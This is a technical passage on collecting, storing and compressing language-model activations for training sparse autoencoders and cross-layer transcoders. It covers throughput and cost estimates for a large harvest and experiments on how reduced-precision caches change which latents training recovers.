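|---|---|
| 1 | All of A, all of B, tokens 1–596 of C |
| 2 | Tokens 597–4,692 of C |
| 3 | Tokens 4,693–6,000 of C, followed by other documents |

The writing thread has to cut the first pass in two places and label each piece of C with its original position. Goodfire stores a document ID, a chunk number and the token positions with each piece so later programs can reassemble the document.

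SAE training would look normal even if every label were off by one token. Researchers would notice the error only when they looked up which words activate a latent and found the neighbouring words instead.

### Six hours on eighty GPUs

Most of the data rates can be calculated from Goodfire's figures and the model's width of 7,168. The calculated rows are for 16-bit activations before compression.

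| | | |
|---|---|---|
| Activations collected | 3 billion, from one layer | Reported |
| Hardware | Ten machines with eight GPUs each | Reported |
| Speed per machine, including harvesting | 14,000 tokens per second | Reported |
| Duration | Six hours | Reported |
| Compressed cache | About 33 TB | Reported |
| Speed of all ten machines | 140,000 tokens per second | Calculated |
| Size of one activation | 14,336 bytes, or 11,000 compressed | Calculated |
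| Cache without compression | 43 TB | Calculated |
| Data leaving the GPUs, per machine | 201 MB per second | Calculated |
| Data written to disk, per machine | 154 MB per second | Calculated |
| Data written to disk, all machines | 1.5 GB per second | Calculated |

The reported numbers are consistent, since 3 billion tokens at 140,000 per second take 5.95 hours. The cache size is also plausible, though Goodfire doesn't name the number format or the compression method. Compression would have had to save 23% of the space if the activations were 16-bit, or 62% if they were 32-bit. A lossless method might save 23% because the exponents of 16-bit activations tend to repeat.

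Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would take "closer to a week", or about 28 times as long, but doesn't describe that approach. To illustrate the problem, it also gives the example of a harvest at 100 tokens per second, which would take 347 days (Goodfire rounds this up to more than a year).

Goodfire reported these figures for its own system, and no outside group appears to have repeated the run. Goodfire doesn't identify the GPUs or the layer, or give the SAE's size or reconstruction quality. Its examples of latents, and of steering the model's reasoning with them, suggest that the activations were usable, but they don't show how the SAE compares with one trained on activations from an ordinary forward pass.

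Goodfire also doesn't report the overhead, meaning how much harvesting slows the server. The closest published measurements are in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, where Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested their own library, DMI-Lib. Like Goodfire's server, DMI-Lib copies activations into a buffer on the GPU and exports them in the background. With seven capture points in every layer, it added an average overhead of 3.6% on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, compared with 46.9% for the standard hooks in PyTorch, the framework behind most research libraries.

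Yu and colleagues measured an overhead of 1.7% to 3.3% when they split a 14-billion-parameter model over several GPUs. Goodfire read only one layer, so a similarly low overhead is plausible for Kimi. However, Yu and colleagues' tests also included generating answers, and their largest model was about a seventieth of Kimi's size.

### From stored documents to SAE training

Goodfire describes the pipeline only up to saving the activations to disk, with one record per document. To mix the documents, the training program could fill a buffer from many records at once, as Elimadi did with cached shards. Alternatively, Anthropic's two-pass shuffle could scatter the 33 terabytes across 330 files of about 100 gigabytes each, then shuffle each file in memory.

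*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) describes a different approach for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model that also uses experts. The project stored activations before training three SAEs, each on about 3.2 billion tokens. Like Bricken and colleagues, it kept only some activations from each text, in this case a random 512, and it drew its batches at random from the whole pool. Discarding the rest would take much more compute for Kimi, because keeping only 512 activations from each 4,096-token text means running the model on eight times as many tokens to collect the same number of activations.

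Storing the activations also lets Kimi generate them faster than the SAE can train on them. Goodfire doesn't state the SAE's width, but one with 131,072 latents would process about 35,000 activations per second on a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Ten machines running Kimi produce four times that many. If the project stores the activations, it can release all 80 GPUs after six hours and train the SAE on one GPU over the following day. Otherwise, it would need four GPUs to train the SAE at the rate Kimi produces activations, or it could slow Kimi down by running it on a single machine for 60 hours.

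### Repeating the harvest for every SAE

The harvest took about 480 GPU hours, compared with 24 for training the assumed SAE. At $3 per GPU hour, the price used for Gemma Scope, the harvest costs $1,440 and the training about $70. Keeping the cache in cloud storage costs $660 a month at $20 per terabyte.

| SAEs trained one after another | New harvest for each | One harvest, stored for a month |
|---|---|---|
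| 1 | $1,510 | $2,170 |
| 5 | $7,550 | $2,450 |
| 20 | $30,200 | $3,500 |

By the break-even condition, storing the activations costs less than regenerating them once the project trains a second SAE, provided it does so within about two months. For one site of Gemma 2 9B, storage at the same cloud price cost more than regeneration after four days. Kimi's forward passes cost much more per byte stored, although part of the gap arises because Kimi's speed was measured and Gemma's was idealized. At the efficiency assumed for Gemma, Kimi's harvest would take about 130 GPU hours instead of 480.

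Hard drives for 33 terabytes cost about $660 at $20 per terabyte, which is less than half the cost of one harvest, and they should last for years. But training an SAE on another layer would require a new harvest unless the project had captured both layers in the first run.

For a small number of SAEs, the inference server saves more money than the cache does. If the naive approach occupied all 80 GPUs for a week, one harvest would cost about $40,000. Running that slow harvest once and caching the activations would be cheaper than running a new fast harvest for each SAE only if the project trained more than 28 SAEs.

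Faster serving would reduce these costs further. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* puts the cost of serving a later model in the family on newer GPUs at $0.14 per million tokens, at the lowest rental price listed. That comes to $420 for 3 billion tokens, excluding harvesting. Dividing the model differently across GPUs may also help. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that spreading the experts of DeepSeek R1, another large mixture-of-experts model, over 96 GPUs gave five times the throughput of plain tensor parallelism.

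Such layouts can complicate harvesting, because different GPUs may hold the activations of different tokens. Larger models may still require them. The newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to LMSYS (2026). At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, more than eight H200s can hold.

### Exporting activations without a custom server

Goodfire had to maintain its own version of SGLang, one of the two leading open-source inference servers. The other, vLLM, now has a built-in feature for exporting activations from chosen layers. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that this feature builds on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the large model checks them. Some draft models take the large model's activations as input, so vLLM could already pass activations to a draft model. The export feature adds a dummy draft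 model that stores these activations instead of proposing tokens, and a connector writes them to files.

The first version made the server wait for each write. The current documentation, vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, describes eight background threads that write the files. It also requires users to turn off splitting long texts into chunks, so very long documents may need more GPU memory.

vLLM writes one file per request, containing the token identifiers and their activations. This keeps the two together, but 3 billion tokens in documents of 1,000 would produce 3 million files of about 14 megabytes each for a model as wide as Kimi. A project would still have to repack and shuffle them. Neither Schmitt-Ulms nor the documentation reports the speed of a harvest on this scale.

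SGLang's documentation lists an option that returns activations with each response and another that attaches a user's own function to chosen parts of the model. Returning activations in responses suits small experiments better than a harvest, because one layer of Kimi produces 115 megabytes of activations for an 8,000-token document. With a custom function, the user still has to write the code for background copying and storage, which makes up most of Goodfire's pipeline.

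Projects that need activations from other parts of the model can use add-ons. DMI-Lib works with vLLM and can capture attention and MLP activations as well as the residual stream. When a model is split over several GPUs, DMI-Lib labels each GPU's part of the activations so that a later program can join them. The plug-in *vLLM-Lens* supports models spread over several machines. In its developers' tests, it was about 20% slower than vLLM without extraction.

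## Compressed caches when many layers or time steps are needed

Goodfire's cache holds one activation per token, from one layer of Kimi. Training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) requires two per token from every layer, the MLP's input and its output. At each layer, the CLT turns the MLP's input into a few active latents, which help predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

Researchers use CLTs to trace how a model arrives at an answer. Since one latent can contribute to many layers, the resulting diagram needs fewer latents than one built from a separate dictionary for each layer. But the cache has to be much larger:

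$$\text{storage} = \text{tokens} \times \text{layers} \times 2 \times \text{activation width} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

The open-source library CLT-Forge gives settings for two CLTs, each trained on eight 80 GB H100 GPUs. The last five rows are calculated assuming one pass over the data.

| | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 16 |
| Activation width | 768 | 2,048 |
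| Latents per layer | 24,576 | 65,536 |
| Training tokens | 209 million | 307 million |
| Precision of training | fp32 | bf16 |
| Training time | 5 h 4 min | 17 h 35 min |
| Bytes per token at that precision | 73,728 | 131,072 |
| Cache at that precision | 15.4 TB | 40.2 TB |
| Cache at 8 bits per number | 3.9 TB | 20.1 TB |
| Read rate at training precision | 845 MB/s | 636 MB/s |
| Read rate at 8 bits | 211 MB/s | 318 MB/s |

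For an SAE at one site of GPT-2 small, activations for the same 209 million tokens would take 0.64 terabytes. The CLT needs 24 times as much, so a modest training run fills several hard drives, and reading the data fast enough also requires several drives.

A project could store only the MLP inputs and recompute the outputs by running the model's own MLPs on them. That halves the cache, but in GPT-2 the MLPs hold two thirds of the weights in each layer, so the project would have to repeat two thirds of the forward pass's computation. Rounding the stored inputs would also introduce errors into the recomputed outputs.

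### How much a cache saves

CLT-Forge recommends its cached mode over on-the-fly generation. How soon a cache becomes worthwhile depends on how much of each training run is spent running the language model.

By the arithmetic used for SAEs, that share is small, because CLTs are enormous. CLT-Forge gives the number of weights as

$$\left(\frac{L(L-1)}{2} + L\right) e\,d^2$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the activation width and $e$ the number of latents per layer divided by $d$. This counts one encoder for each layer and one decoder for each pair of different layers. (It leaves out the decoders from a layer's latents to its own MLP, which would add about 12%.) With $e = 48$, a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B has 27.4 billion weights, many times more than the model it explains. The CLT in the table has $e = 32$ and about 18 billion.

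Training the CLT on one token therefore takes about 110 billion FLOP if the program computes every latent, while Llama's forward pass takes about 2 billion. For a standard transformer, the ratio of generation compute to training compute is roughly $8/(L \times e)$, so it falls as the model gets deeper. If skipping inactive latents leaves only the encoders' forward pass, training takes about 4 billion FLOP per token, and running Llama takes nearly half as much.

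The reported training time gives another way to estimate the share. The Llama run used eight GPUs for 17.6 hours, or 141 GPU hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, one GPU could run Llama over all 307 million tokens in 25 minutes. But CLT-Forge splits a CLT's latents across GPUs, as Gemma Scope did with its wider SAEs, so a simple implementation might repeat the same forward pass on all eight GPUs.

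| Generating activations for 307 million tokens | GPU hours | Compared with the 141-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| One efficient forward pass | 0.4 | 0.3% |
| The same pass repeated on eight GPUs | 3.3 | 2.4% |
| Repeated on eight GPUs at a tenth of the speed | 33 | 24% |

So the gain from a cache depends heavily on how well the on-the-fly mode is written. At $3 per GPU hour, the forward passes cost between $1 and $100. Keeping 40 terabytes in the cloud costs about $800 a month at $20 per terabyte, so even if the passes cost $100, it would take eight training runs a month to justify the cache. Compressing the cache to a quarter of its size reduces that to two or three runs. On bare hard drives that last five years, the full cache costs about $13 a month, which is less than one slow repetition of the forward pass.

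Building the cache also takes time. *ZeroGraph* (2026) reports a measured example from a different kind of training, in which separate blocks of a language model learn from stored activations at their boundaries. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-1.5B, filling a 72-gibibyte cache took 618 seconds. Each later run took 99 seconds with the cache and 116 seconds without it. The number of runs needed to recover the time is

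$$\frac{\text{time to build the cache}}{\text{time saved per run}} = \frac{618}{17.3} \approx 36$$

The experiment stopped at 16 runs, when the average time per run with the cache, including the time to build it, was still 138 seconds. The average cost in dollars had already fallen below that of regenerating activations, so the better choice can depend on whether a project is short of time or money. The stored activations matched freshly generated ones bit for bit, so the comparison of speed and cost involved no loss from rounding.

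### Packing all the layers together

CLT-Forge splits its cache into fixed-size chunks. It rounds the activations in each chunk to evenly spaced levels, with a separate scale factor for each layer, and then compresses each chunk independently. Several workers can write chunks in parallel, and the training program streams and decompresses them as it runs.

The separate scale factors are needed because activations differ greatly in size between layers. Suppose an 8-bit format stores values between −4 and 4 in one layer and between −400 and 400 in another. A single scale for both layers has to reach 400, so neighbouring levels are about 3.1 apart and every value in the first layer is rounded to −3.1, 0 or 3.1. With its own scale, that layer's levels are 0.03 apart. The scales take up almost no space, since Llama needs only 32 of them, one for the inputs and one for the outputs of each layer.

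A per-layer scale doesn't help when the values within one layer are just as uneven. If a few channels (individual entries of the activation vector) are a hundred times larger than the rest, they set the rounding step for every channel. Likewise, if the scale comes from the largest value in a chunk, one extreme token makes the rounding coarser for every other token in that chunk.

The compression step after rounding is lossless. Most rounded values fall on a few levels near zero, and a compressor can save space by giving these common levels shorter codes. Each chunk is compressed independently, so a program can read one without decompressing those before it, and a damaged chunk doesn't make the others unreadable.

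However, a program can't fetch a single token from a compressed chunk without unpacking at least part of it. That matters more for CLTs than for SAEs because CLT records are larger, and Jane Street suggested that random reads might compete with a full shuffle for records of around 500 kilobytes. In bf16, one token's CLT record takes 131 kilobytes for Llama-3.2-1B and 524 kilobytes for Llama-3.1-8B. An uncompressed cache for the larger model might therefore need no shuffle, but it would take several times the disk space.

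Shuffling in memory is also harder with so many layers. A 10-gigabyte buffer holds 2.4 million bf16 activations from one site of Llama-3.2-1B, but only 76,000 tokens when each comes with 32 vectors. With contexts of 1,024 tokens and CLT-Forge's batches of 8,192, each SAE batch would contain about 3 tokens from each context, and each CLT batch about 110. Keeping the buffer in 8-bit form until a batch leaves it would halve the CLT's figure to about 55. It would be better to scatter the tokens of each context over many chunks before compressing them, keeping all 32 vectors of a token together so that the layers still match.

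Another library, *decode clt*, also splits a CLT's latents across GPUs. It trains from activations saved on the same machine or streamed from a server, and its description lists the streamed option as a later addition. With a server, the network becomes the constraint. If each of eight GPUs fetched its own uncompressed copy for the Llama run, the server would have to send 5 gigabytes per second. Compressing the chunks, or sending each chunk to the machine once and passing it between the GPUs there, would reduce this.

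CLT-Forge reports that its trained CLTs capture about 75% of the variation in the MLP outputs for both GPT-2 and Llama. These results don't isolate the effect of compression. That would require training a second CLT from an uncompressed cache, on the same tokens in the same order, and comparing the two CLTs' latents as well as their reconstructions.

### Discarding activations before writing them

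A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each time step. It runs the whole network at every step, so generating one picture in thirty steps produces thirty sets of activations to store. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, trained SAEs on two such models, FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, to steer them away from harmful images. They had a practical storage budget of about 2 terabytes and reduced the activations before writing them to disk.

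The next table shows the effect of these reductions on the activations from one 256-by-256-pixel picture at one site of FLUX. It assumes 256 image tokens, one per patch of the picture, and an activation width of 3,072. Xue and colleagues don't say how many tokens they kept, so the 64 here is only an example.

| Activations kept | Size in fp16 |
|---|---|
| Everything, with and without the prompt | 94.4 MB |
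| Only the pass with the prompt | 47.2 MB |
| One step in six | 7.9 MB |
| 64 of the 256 tokens | 2.0 MB |
| 1,024 numbers per token instead of 3,072 | 0.7 MB |

In classifier-free guidance, the model predicts the noise at each step once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Xue and colleagues make their first saving by storing only the activations computed with the prompt. An SAE trained on them gets no data on how the model behaves without a prompt, which is reasonable if the aim is to find what a harmful prompt triggers.

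Keeping every sixth step leaves five of the thirty. Neighbouring steps process nearly the same image, so their activations are probably very similar. But a regular interval selects the same five noise levels for every image, and an SAE used to steer the model may be applied at levels it wasn't trained on. In their case studies, Xue and colleagues found that intervening at later steps had a stronger effect on safety, so the steps aren't interchangeable. Choosing five steps at random for each image would take the same space and cover all thirty across the dataset.

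When adapting an SAE to a new kind of harm, the pipeline keeps the text encoder's output for every step. The text encoder reads only the prompt, so its output doesn't change between steps, and storing it once per image would lose nothing.

The token subset is fixed too. Bricken and colleagues also kept only some tokens from each text, but the image pipeline saves the same positions every time. If those positions miss the corners, the SAE never trains on activations from there. Attention partly makes up for this by letting each patch carry some information about the others.

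Projection loses information from every example, whereas dropping steps and tokens leaves the remaining examples intact. The pipeline multiplies each activation by a fixed matrix that turns its $C$ numbers into 1,024 weighted sums. The matrix is generated from a random seed, so it isn't designed to preserve the directions that matter most to the model. If $C$ is 3,072, the projection erases 2,048 dimensions, and two activations that differ only within those dimensions become identical.

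Random projection preserves distances between vectors fairly well, which makes it useful for finding similar items, but it increases interference between the many simultaneously active directions that an SAE needs to separate. Two unrelated directions in $n$ dimensions typically have an overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.018 in 3,072 dimensions and 0.031 in 1,024. If 50 other latents are active at equal strength, their combined interference with one more is about $\sqrt{50}$ times as large, so projecting from 3,072 to 1,024 dimensions raises it from 13% to 22% of that latent's own signal. Weak latents disappear first. The damage can be severe in language models. When Yeung retrained SAEs on compressed GPT-2 caches, random projection preserved 2.8% of the latents and PCA, a projection fitted to the data, preserved 7.8%. The simplest 4-bit format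 preserved 15.6%, and changing only the random seed preserved 23.0%.

Xue and colleagues save the matrix and the list of token positions. They need both to adapt an SAE to a new kind of harm, because they freeze its encoder and retrain only the decoder on a small set of new activations. A different matrix would give the encoder inputs unlike those it was trained on. A fifth of the examples in this second stage come from the old cache, to keep the SAE from drifting away from what it learned first.

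The full method, which also chooses where in the model to intervene, lowered the share of FLUX images flagged as unsafe from 24.7% to 11.5%. SAEs can evidently still be useful for steering after all these reductions. But the experiments vary where and how the method intervenes, not how much data is discarded, so they don't show whether a cache with full-width activations would have given better results.

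The project seems to have enough storage for that comparison. In their fixed-budget experiments, Xue and colleagues trained on at most 900 cached samples per position. Even if each sample covers two images, one from a harmful prompt and one from its safe rewrite, the unreduced activations in the example would take about 170 gigabytes per position, less than a tenth of the project's storage.

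## What reduced-precision storage does to the learned latents

Yeung isolated the effect of compression on the latents of ordinary SAEs by training one SAE on fp32 activations and another on a compressed copy, then counting how many of the first SAE's latents reappeared in the second. When each channel had its own scale, storing activations in 4 bits changed fewer latents than retraining with a new random seed did. 4-bit storage without per-channel scales changed more latents than a new seed. Neither *CLT-Forge* nor Xue and colleagues isolated the effect of compression on the latents they trained.

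### Two SAEs that differ only in their stored numbers

For each site, Yeung ran the language model once and saved an fp32 cache, then converted the cache shard by shard with a codec, a rule for writing activations in fewer bytes and reading them back. Two SAEs with the same random seed start from the same weights and train on the same tokens in the same order, so any difference between them comes from the stored numbers.

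| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream sites | Layer 6 | Layers 8 and 16 |
| Tokens in each cache | 20 million | 10 million |
| Precision of the forward pass | fp32 | bf16 |
| Latents | 12,288 | 16,384 |
| Active latents per token | 32 | 32 |
| Presentations | 33 million | 24.6 million |

The same latent can have a different index in each SAE, so the comparison has to match latents by their activations. Yeung ran both SAEs on 500,000 held-out tokens in fp32 and correlated each latent of the reference SAE with every latent of the other. A correlation of 1 means two latents rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. A reference latent counts as retained if its best match has a correlation above 0.9.

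The count includes only latents that respond to more than 0.1% of the tokens (about 40% of each dictionary), because correlations for rarer latents are unstable. With so many candidates, some latents could match by chance, but a test with scrambled candidates put this effect at no more than 0.06 percentage points.

### The ceiling and the seed floor

A retention figure means little without knowing what the same test gives on undegraded data. Yeung measured two reference points. Retraining with the same seed on identical bytes reproduced every latent exactly, on both an Apple M5 and an NVIDIA A100, so the ceiling is 100%. Retraining on the same fp32 cache with a different seed gives the seed floor, which was 23.0% for GPT-2 small, 15.7% for layer 8 of Pythia, and 18.4% for layer 16 of Pythia.

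These low floors fit the results of Paulo and Belrose (2025) in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, even after 8 billion tokens. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. The overlap rose with longer training and fell as they added latents. Paulo and Belrose attribute the low overlap to the training problem having many solutions that training can settle into.

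Paulo and Belrose compared the latents' weights instead of their activations, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the floors above. Under a similar criterion, the GPT-2 floor becomes 30.6%.

A new seed normally changes both the starting weights and the order of the data. When Yeung changed only the starting weights, retention was 23.3%, indistinguishable from the floor measured when both change.

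The floor is a useful comparison because researchers pick seeds arbitrarily and rarely think the choice damages their data. If a codec retains more latents than a new seed does, it causes less change than researchers already accept.

### How much each format preserves

For GPT-2 small, the formats range from almost 60% retention to almost none:

| Stored activations | Bytes per token | Latents retained |
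|---|---|---|
| fp32, same seed | 3,072 | 100% |
| fp16 | 1,536 | 59.3% |
| bf16 | 1,536 | 55.6% |
| int8, standardized and rotated | 772 | 52.7% |
| int8, one scale per token | 772 | 46.6% |
| int4, standardized | 388 | 38.0% |
| int4, standardized and rotated | 388 | 37.7% |
| **fp32, new seed (the seed floor)** | **3,072** | **23.0%** |
| int4, one scale per token | 388 | 16.0% |
| PCA, 256 numbers | 512 | 7.8% |
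| Random projection, 256 numbers | 512 | 2.8% |

The figures for bf16, plain int8, PCA and random projection come from single runs, while those for the other compressed formats are averages over three seeds. Individual runs fell within about one percentage point of those averages, and Yeung treats single runs within two points of each other as tied.

fp16 does better than the other 16-bit format because it keeps more digits, and GPT-2's activations at this site evidently fit within its narrower range. PCA and random projection, which keep only 256 numbers per activation, take up more space than 4-bit storage and do much worse.

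The codecs ranked in the same order on Pythia, but with different percentages. The standardized and rotated 4-bit format retained about 26% at both layers, again above the floor. With one scale per token, 4-bit storage retained 2.8% at layer 8 and 0.8% at layer 16.

All these comparisons use the same seed on both sides, which favors the compressed cache. Yeung also trained SAEs on compressed caches with a new seed and compared them with the original fp32 SAE. Retention was 24.5% for rotated int8 and 23.5% for rotated int4, about the same as for a new seed alone. Someone who trains only one SAE therefore ends up about as far from another person's fp32 SAE with either rotated cache as with an fp32 cache. With a new seed and int4 using one scale per token, retention was only 14.2%.

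### Why one scale per token fails

The simplest 4-bit codec finds the largest absolute value in a token's activation, divides it by 7 to get a step size, and rounds every entry to a whole number of steps between −7 and 7. This wastes most of the precision if one channel is much larger than the others. Take an invented activation with four channels:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
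|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | −2.1 | 1.4 | 70 |
| One scale per token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Standardized first | 0.9 | −2.1 | 1.5 | 70.2 |

In the second row, the step size is 70 ÷ 7 = 10, so everything smaller than 5 becomes zero. Any other token with small values in the first three channels and 70 in the fourth would look identical, so the SAE couldn't learn from their differences.

Standardizing means subtracting each channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the channel varies. Suppose the first three channels have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the fourth has an average of 66 and a standard deviation of 3. The activation becomes 0.53, −1.4, 0.93 and 1.33. The largest absolute value is now 1.4 and the step size is 0.2, so all four channels keep useful detail. The program reverses the calculation when it reads the activation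 back.

The same averages and standard deviations are used for the whole cache, so GPT-2 small needs only 1,536 extra stored numbers in total. On the real cache, standardizing cut the average rounding error from 46% of the activations' size to 10% and raised retention from 16.0% to 38.0%, without changing the number of bytes per token.

The two 4-bit formats are no longer the same size after lossless compression. Compression with zstd shrinks the simple format to 146 bytes per token, but the standardized format only to 304. The simple format presumably compresses better because many of its values have become zero. Anyone who compares codecs only by file size could easily choose the wrong one.

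The rotated codecs apply a fixed random rotation to the standardized channels before rounding, to spread any remaining large values across all the channels. In Yeung's tests the rotation made no measurable difference at 4 bits, so a project can leave it out. Another fix, storing the 16 largest channels in fp16 and the rest in 4 bits, retained 37.6% of latents but took 412 bytes per token instead of 388.

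Uneven channels do less harm at 8 bits. On GPT-2, 8-bit storage with one scale per token still retained twice as many latents as training with a new seed did. Yeung didn't test the per-layer scales that *CLT-Forge* uses.

### Why changing a millionth of the values matters

Rounding to fp16 changes the activations by about 0.02%, yet about 40% of the latents don't reappear. To find out how small a change has to be before it stops mattering, Yeung altered the fp32 cache directly and retrained. The smallest possible change to an fp32 number depends on its size. For example, the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012.

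| Change to the fp32 cache | Latents retained |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One value, by the smallest step | 99.98% |
| 77 values, by the smallest step | 69.9% |
| 15,335 values (a millionth of the cache), by the smallest step | 70.5% |
| Noise on all values, a ten-millionth of their size | 66.0% |
| Noise on all values, a ten-thousandth of their size | 60.6% |
| Rounding to fp16 | 60.6% |
| Noise on all values, a hundredth of their size | 51.2% |

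Changing one in a million values by the smallest step loses about three quarters as many latents as fp16 does, although the change is a hundred million times smaller. Most of the missing latents have shifted rather than vanished. Lowering the correlation required for a match to 0.7 raises retention after the one-in-a-million change from 70.5% to 89.8%.

This seems to happen because training amplifies early differences. Each update depends on the current weights, so a slight difference in the weights changes the next update, and so on for thousands of steps. TopK SAEs may amplify the differences further, because when two latents have nearly equal activations, a small change can switch which one the SAE keeps for a token.

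Yeung tested whether timing matters by copying a training run and changing one batch of activations by a ten-millionth of their size. When the change was in the first of 8,000 batches, the final SAEs shared 64.7% of their latents, about the same as when every batch was changed. They shared 99.9% when the change was at step 4,000, and 100% when it was at step 6,000 or later.

Timing also explains why changing one value had almost no effect. That value entered training twice, at steps 112 and 4,970. The first time, rounding erased its effect on the weights within a few steps, and the second time was too late in training to matter. With 77 altered values scattered through the cache, one enters training about every 63 steps on average, so several arrive early and some are likely to have a lasting effect.

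The timing experiment used only one seed, and Yeung didn't test this batch change between steps 0 and 4,000. The first batch also sets the starting value of the decoder's bias, so part of its effect may come from the SAE's initialization.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found the same sensitivity in other neural networks by changing weights instead of data. Changing as little as one weight at the start of training reliably made two otherwise identical runs diverge, but the same change later in training did not.

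Almost any change to the cache, if it comes early enough, lowers retention to between 66% and 70%, so a retention of 60% doesn't mean that fp16 corrupted 40% of the information. Yeung advises against subtracting this loss from a codec's result, because the loss and the codec's own effect may not simply add up. It is safer to compare the result with both the 66–70% level and the seed floor. Standardized int4 lies about a third of the way from the floor to that level, and rotated int8 about two thirds.

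The same sensitivity matters to anyone who needs to reproduce an SAE exactly. Regenerated activations must match the originals bit for bit, at least early in training. Reusing the original cache removes that source of variation.

### Which latents disappear

Of GPT-2's 4,860 counted latents, 774 appeared in all three fp32 SAEs that differed only by seed. A good codec preserves most of these seed-stable latents:

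| Codec | Seed-stable latents retained | Other latents retained |
|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 95.7% | 54.0% |
| int8, standardized and rotated | 94.2% | 46.2% |
| int4, standardized and rotated | 88.8% | 28.0% |
| int4, one scale per token | 58.9% | 7.4% |

Most of the latents lost to a good codec are ones that a new seed would have replaced anyway. This helps projects that train several SAEs and trust only the latents they share. With rotated 4-bit storage, only 0.9% of the seed-stable latents were missing under all three seeds. With one scale per token, 24.2% were missing under all three, and training more SAEs wouldn't recover them.

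The seed-stable latents tend to be the strongly active ones. Yeung used how often and how strongly a latent fires in a single SAE to predict whether it would reappear under other seeds. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the prediction ranked the stable one higher about 85% of the time. This kind of training reliably finds the stable latents, but the language model itself doesn't necessarily use them.

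Latents matched by correlation could still differ in what they do, so Yeung sampled 300 latents, removed each one's contribution from GPT-2's residual stream, and recorded how the next-token predictions changed. For 38.7% of the latents, removing the best match from the standardized 4-bit SAE had nearly the same effect. The figure was about 23% with new seeds and 12.7% with one scale per token. The three conditions rank in the same order by correlation.

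### Why cheaper checks can't certify a cache

Retraining an SAE for every codec takes time, and two quicker checks seem attractive. One is to look at explained variance, the share of the variation in held-out activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures. The other is to run a finished SAE on both the original and the compressed activations, without retraining it, and correlate each latent with itself. For GPT-2, the first training seed gives these results:

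| Codec | Explained variance after retraining | Latents above 0.9 in the finished SAE | Latents retained after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 86.5% | 100.0% | 60.6% |
| int8, standardized and rotated | 86.4% | 100.0% | 53.8% |
| int6, one scale per token | 86.4% | 99.9% | 38.0% |
| int4, 16 channels in fp16 | 86.4% | 99.9% | 37.6% |
| int4, one scale per token | 80.3% | 36.7% | 15.6% |

Both checks detect the failed codec in the last row, but not the large differences between the other rows. Explained variance stays the same because many different dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well.

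In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found the same gap when they varied the amount of data instead of its precision. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reconstruction quality of one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of their latents closely matched that SAE's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A reconstruction score near its maximum is therefore poor evidence that more data would leave an SAE's latents largely unchanged.

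The finished-SAE check comes from work on compressed models. Duan (2026) used it in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* to test how rounding a language model's weights affects existing latents. With 7-bit weights, Gemma 2 2B became slightly better at predicting text, but 18.7% of its active latents fell to a correlation of 0.9 or below. The check suits that question because the SAE is already trained and only the model changes.

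For a training cache, the check doesn't capture how small differences grow over thousands of updates. It ranks the codecs almost perfectly, but so does the distance between the original and compressed activations, which doesn't require an SAE. Neither measure predicts how many latents will be retained after retraining. For rotated int8, the average correlation in the finished SAE was 0.9992 at all three sites, while retention after retraining was 54% on GPT-2 and 43% and 38% on the two Pythia layers.

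Checking stored activations with a finished SAE is still the right test when the cache won't be used for training, as with Anthropic's store of activations for finding examples of each latent. For that purpose, fp16 and even the better 4-bit formats on GPT-2 are nearly as good as fp32.

Average scores can also hide damage to rare inputs. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, Goodfire generated activations on the fly instead of storing them, and tried lower precision for the SAE's weights and for the running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps. Storing those averages in 8 bits had no measurable effect on a benchmark of 113 classification tasks. But on the first token of each text, where Gemma 2 2B's activations are about 14 times larger than usual, the reconstruction error was 23 times that of the full-precision SAE. This is a severe test because Goodfire had left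 these tokens out of training.

Yeung's count has a similar limitation, because it excludes latents that activate on fewer than one token in a thousand. A safety researcher looking for a rare behaviour would need to test those latents separately, on far more tokens.

### Computing activations in bf16

Activations can lose precision before they are compressed, because running the language model in bf16 introduces rounding at every layer. Llama Scope did this to save memory. Yeung recomputed the GPT-2 activations in bf16 and stored them in fp32. Over three seeds, SAEs trained on them retained 49.7% to 51.2% of the original latents. SAEs trained on activations computed in fp32 and stored in rotated int8 retained 51.6% to 53.8%, and those activations took up about a quarter of the bytes.

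Running the forward pass in bf16, an ordinary speed setting, changed slightly more latents than deliberate 8-bit compression. The difference was 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points, and it shrank to less than one point, which counts as a tie, when training ran three times as long. The bf16 forward pass also ran 2.2 times as fast, and at these sizes the speed is probably worth the small loss in fidelity.

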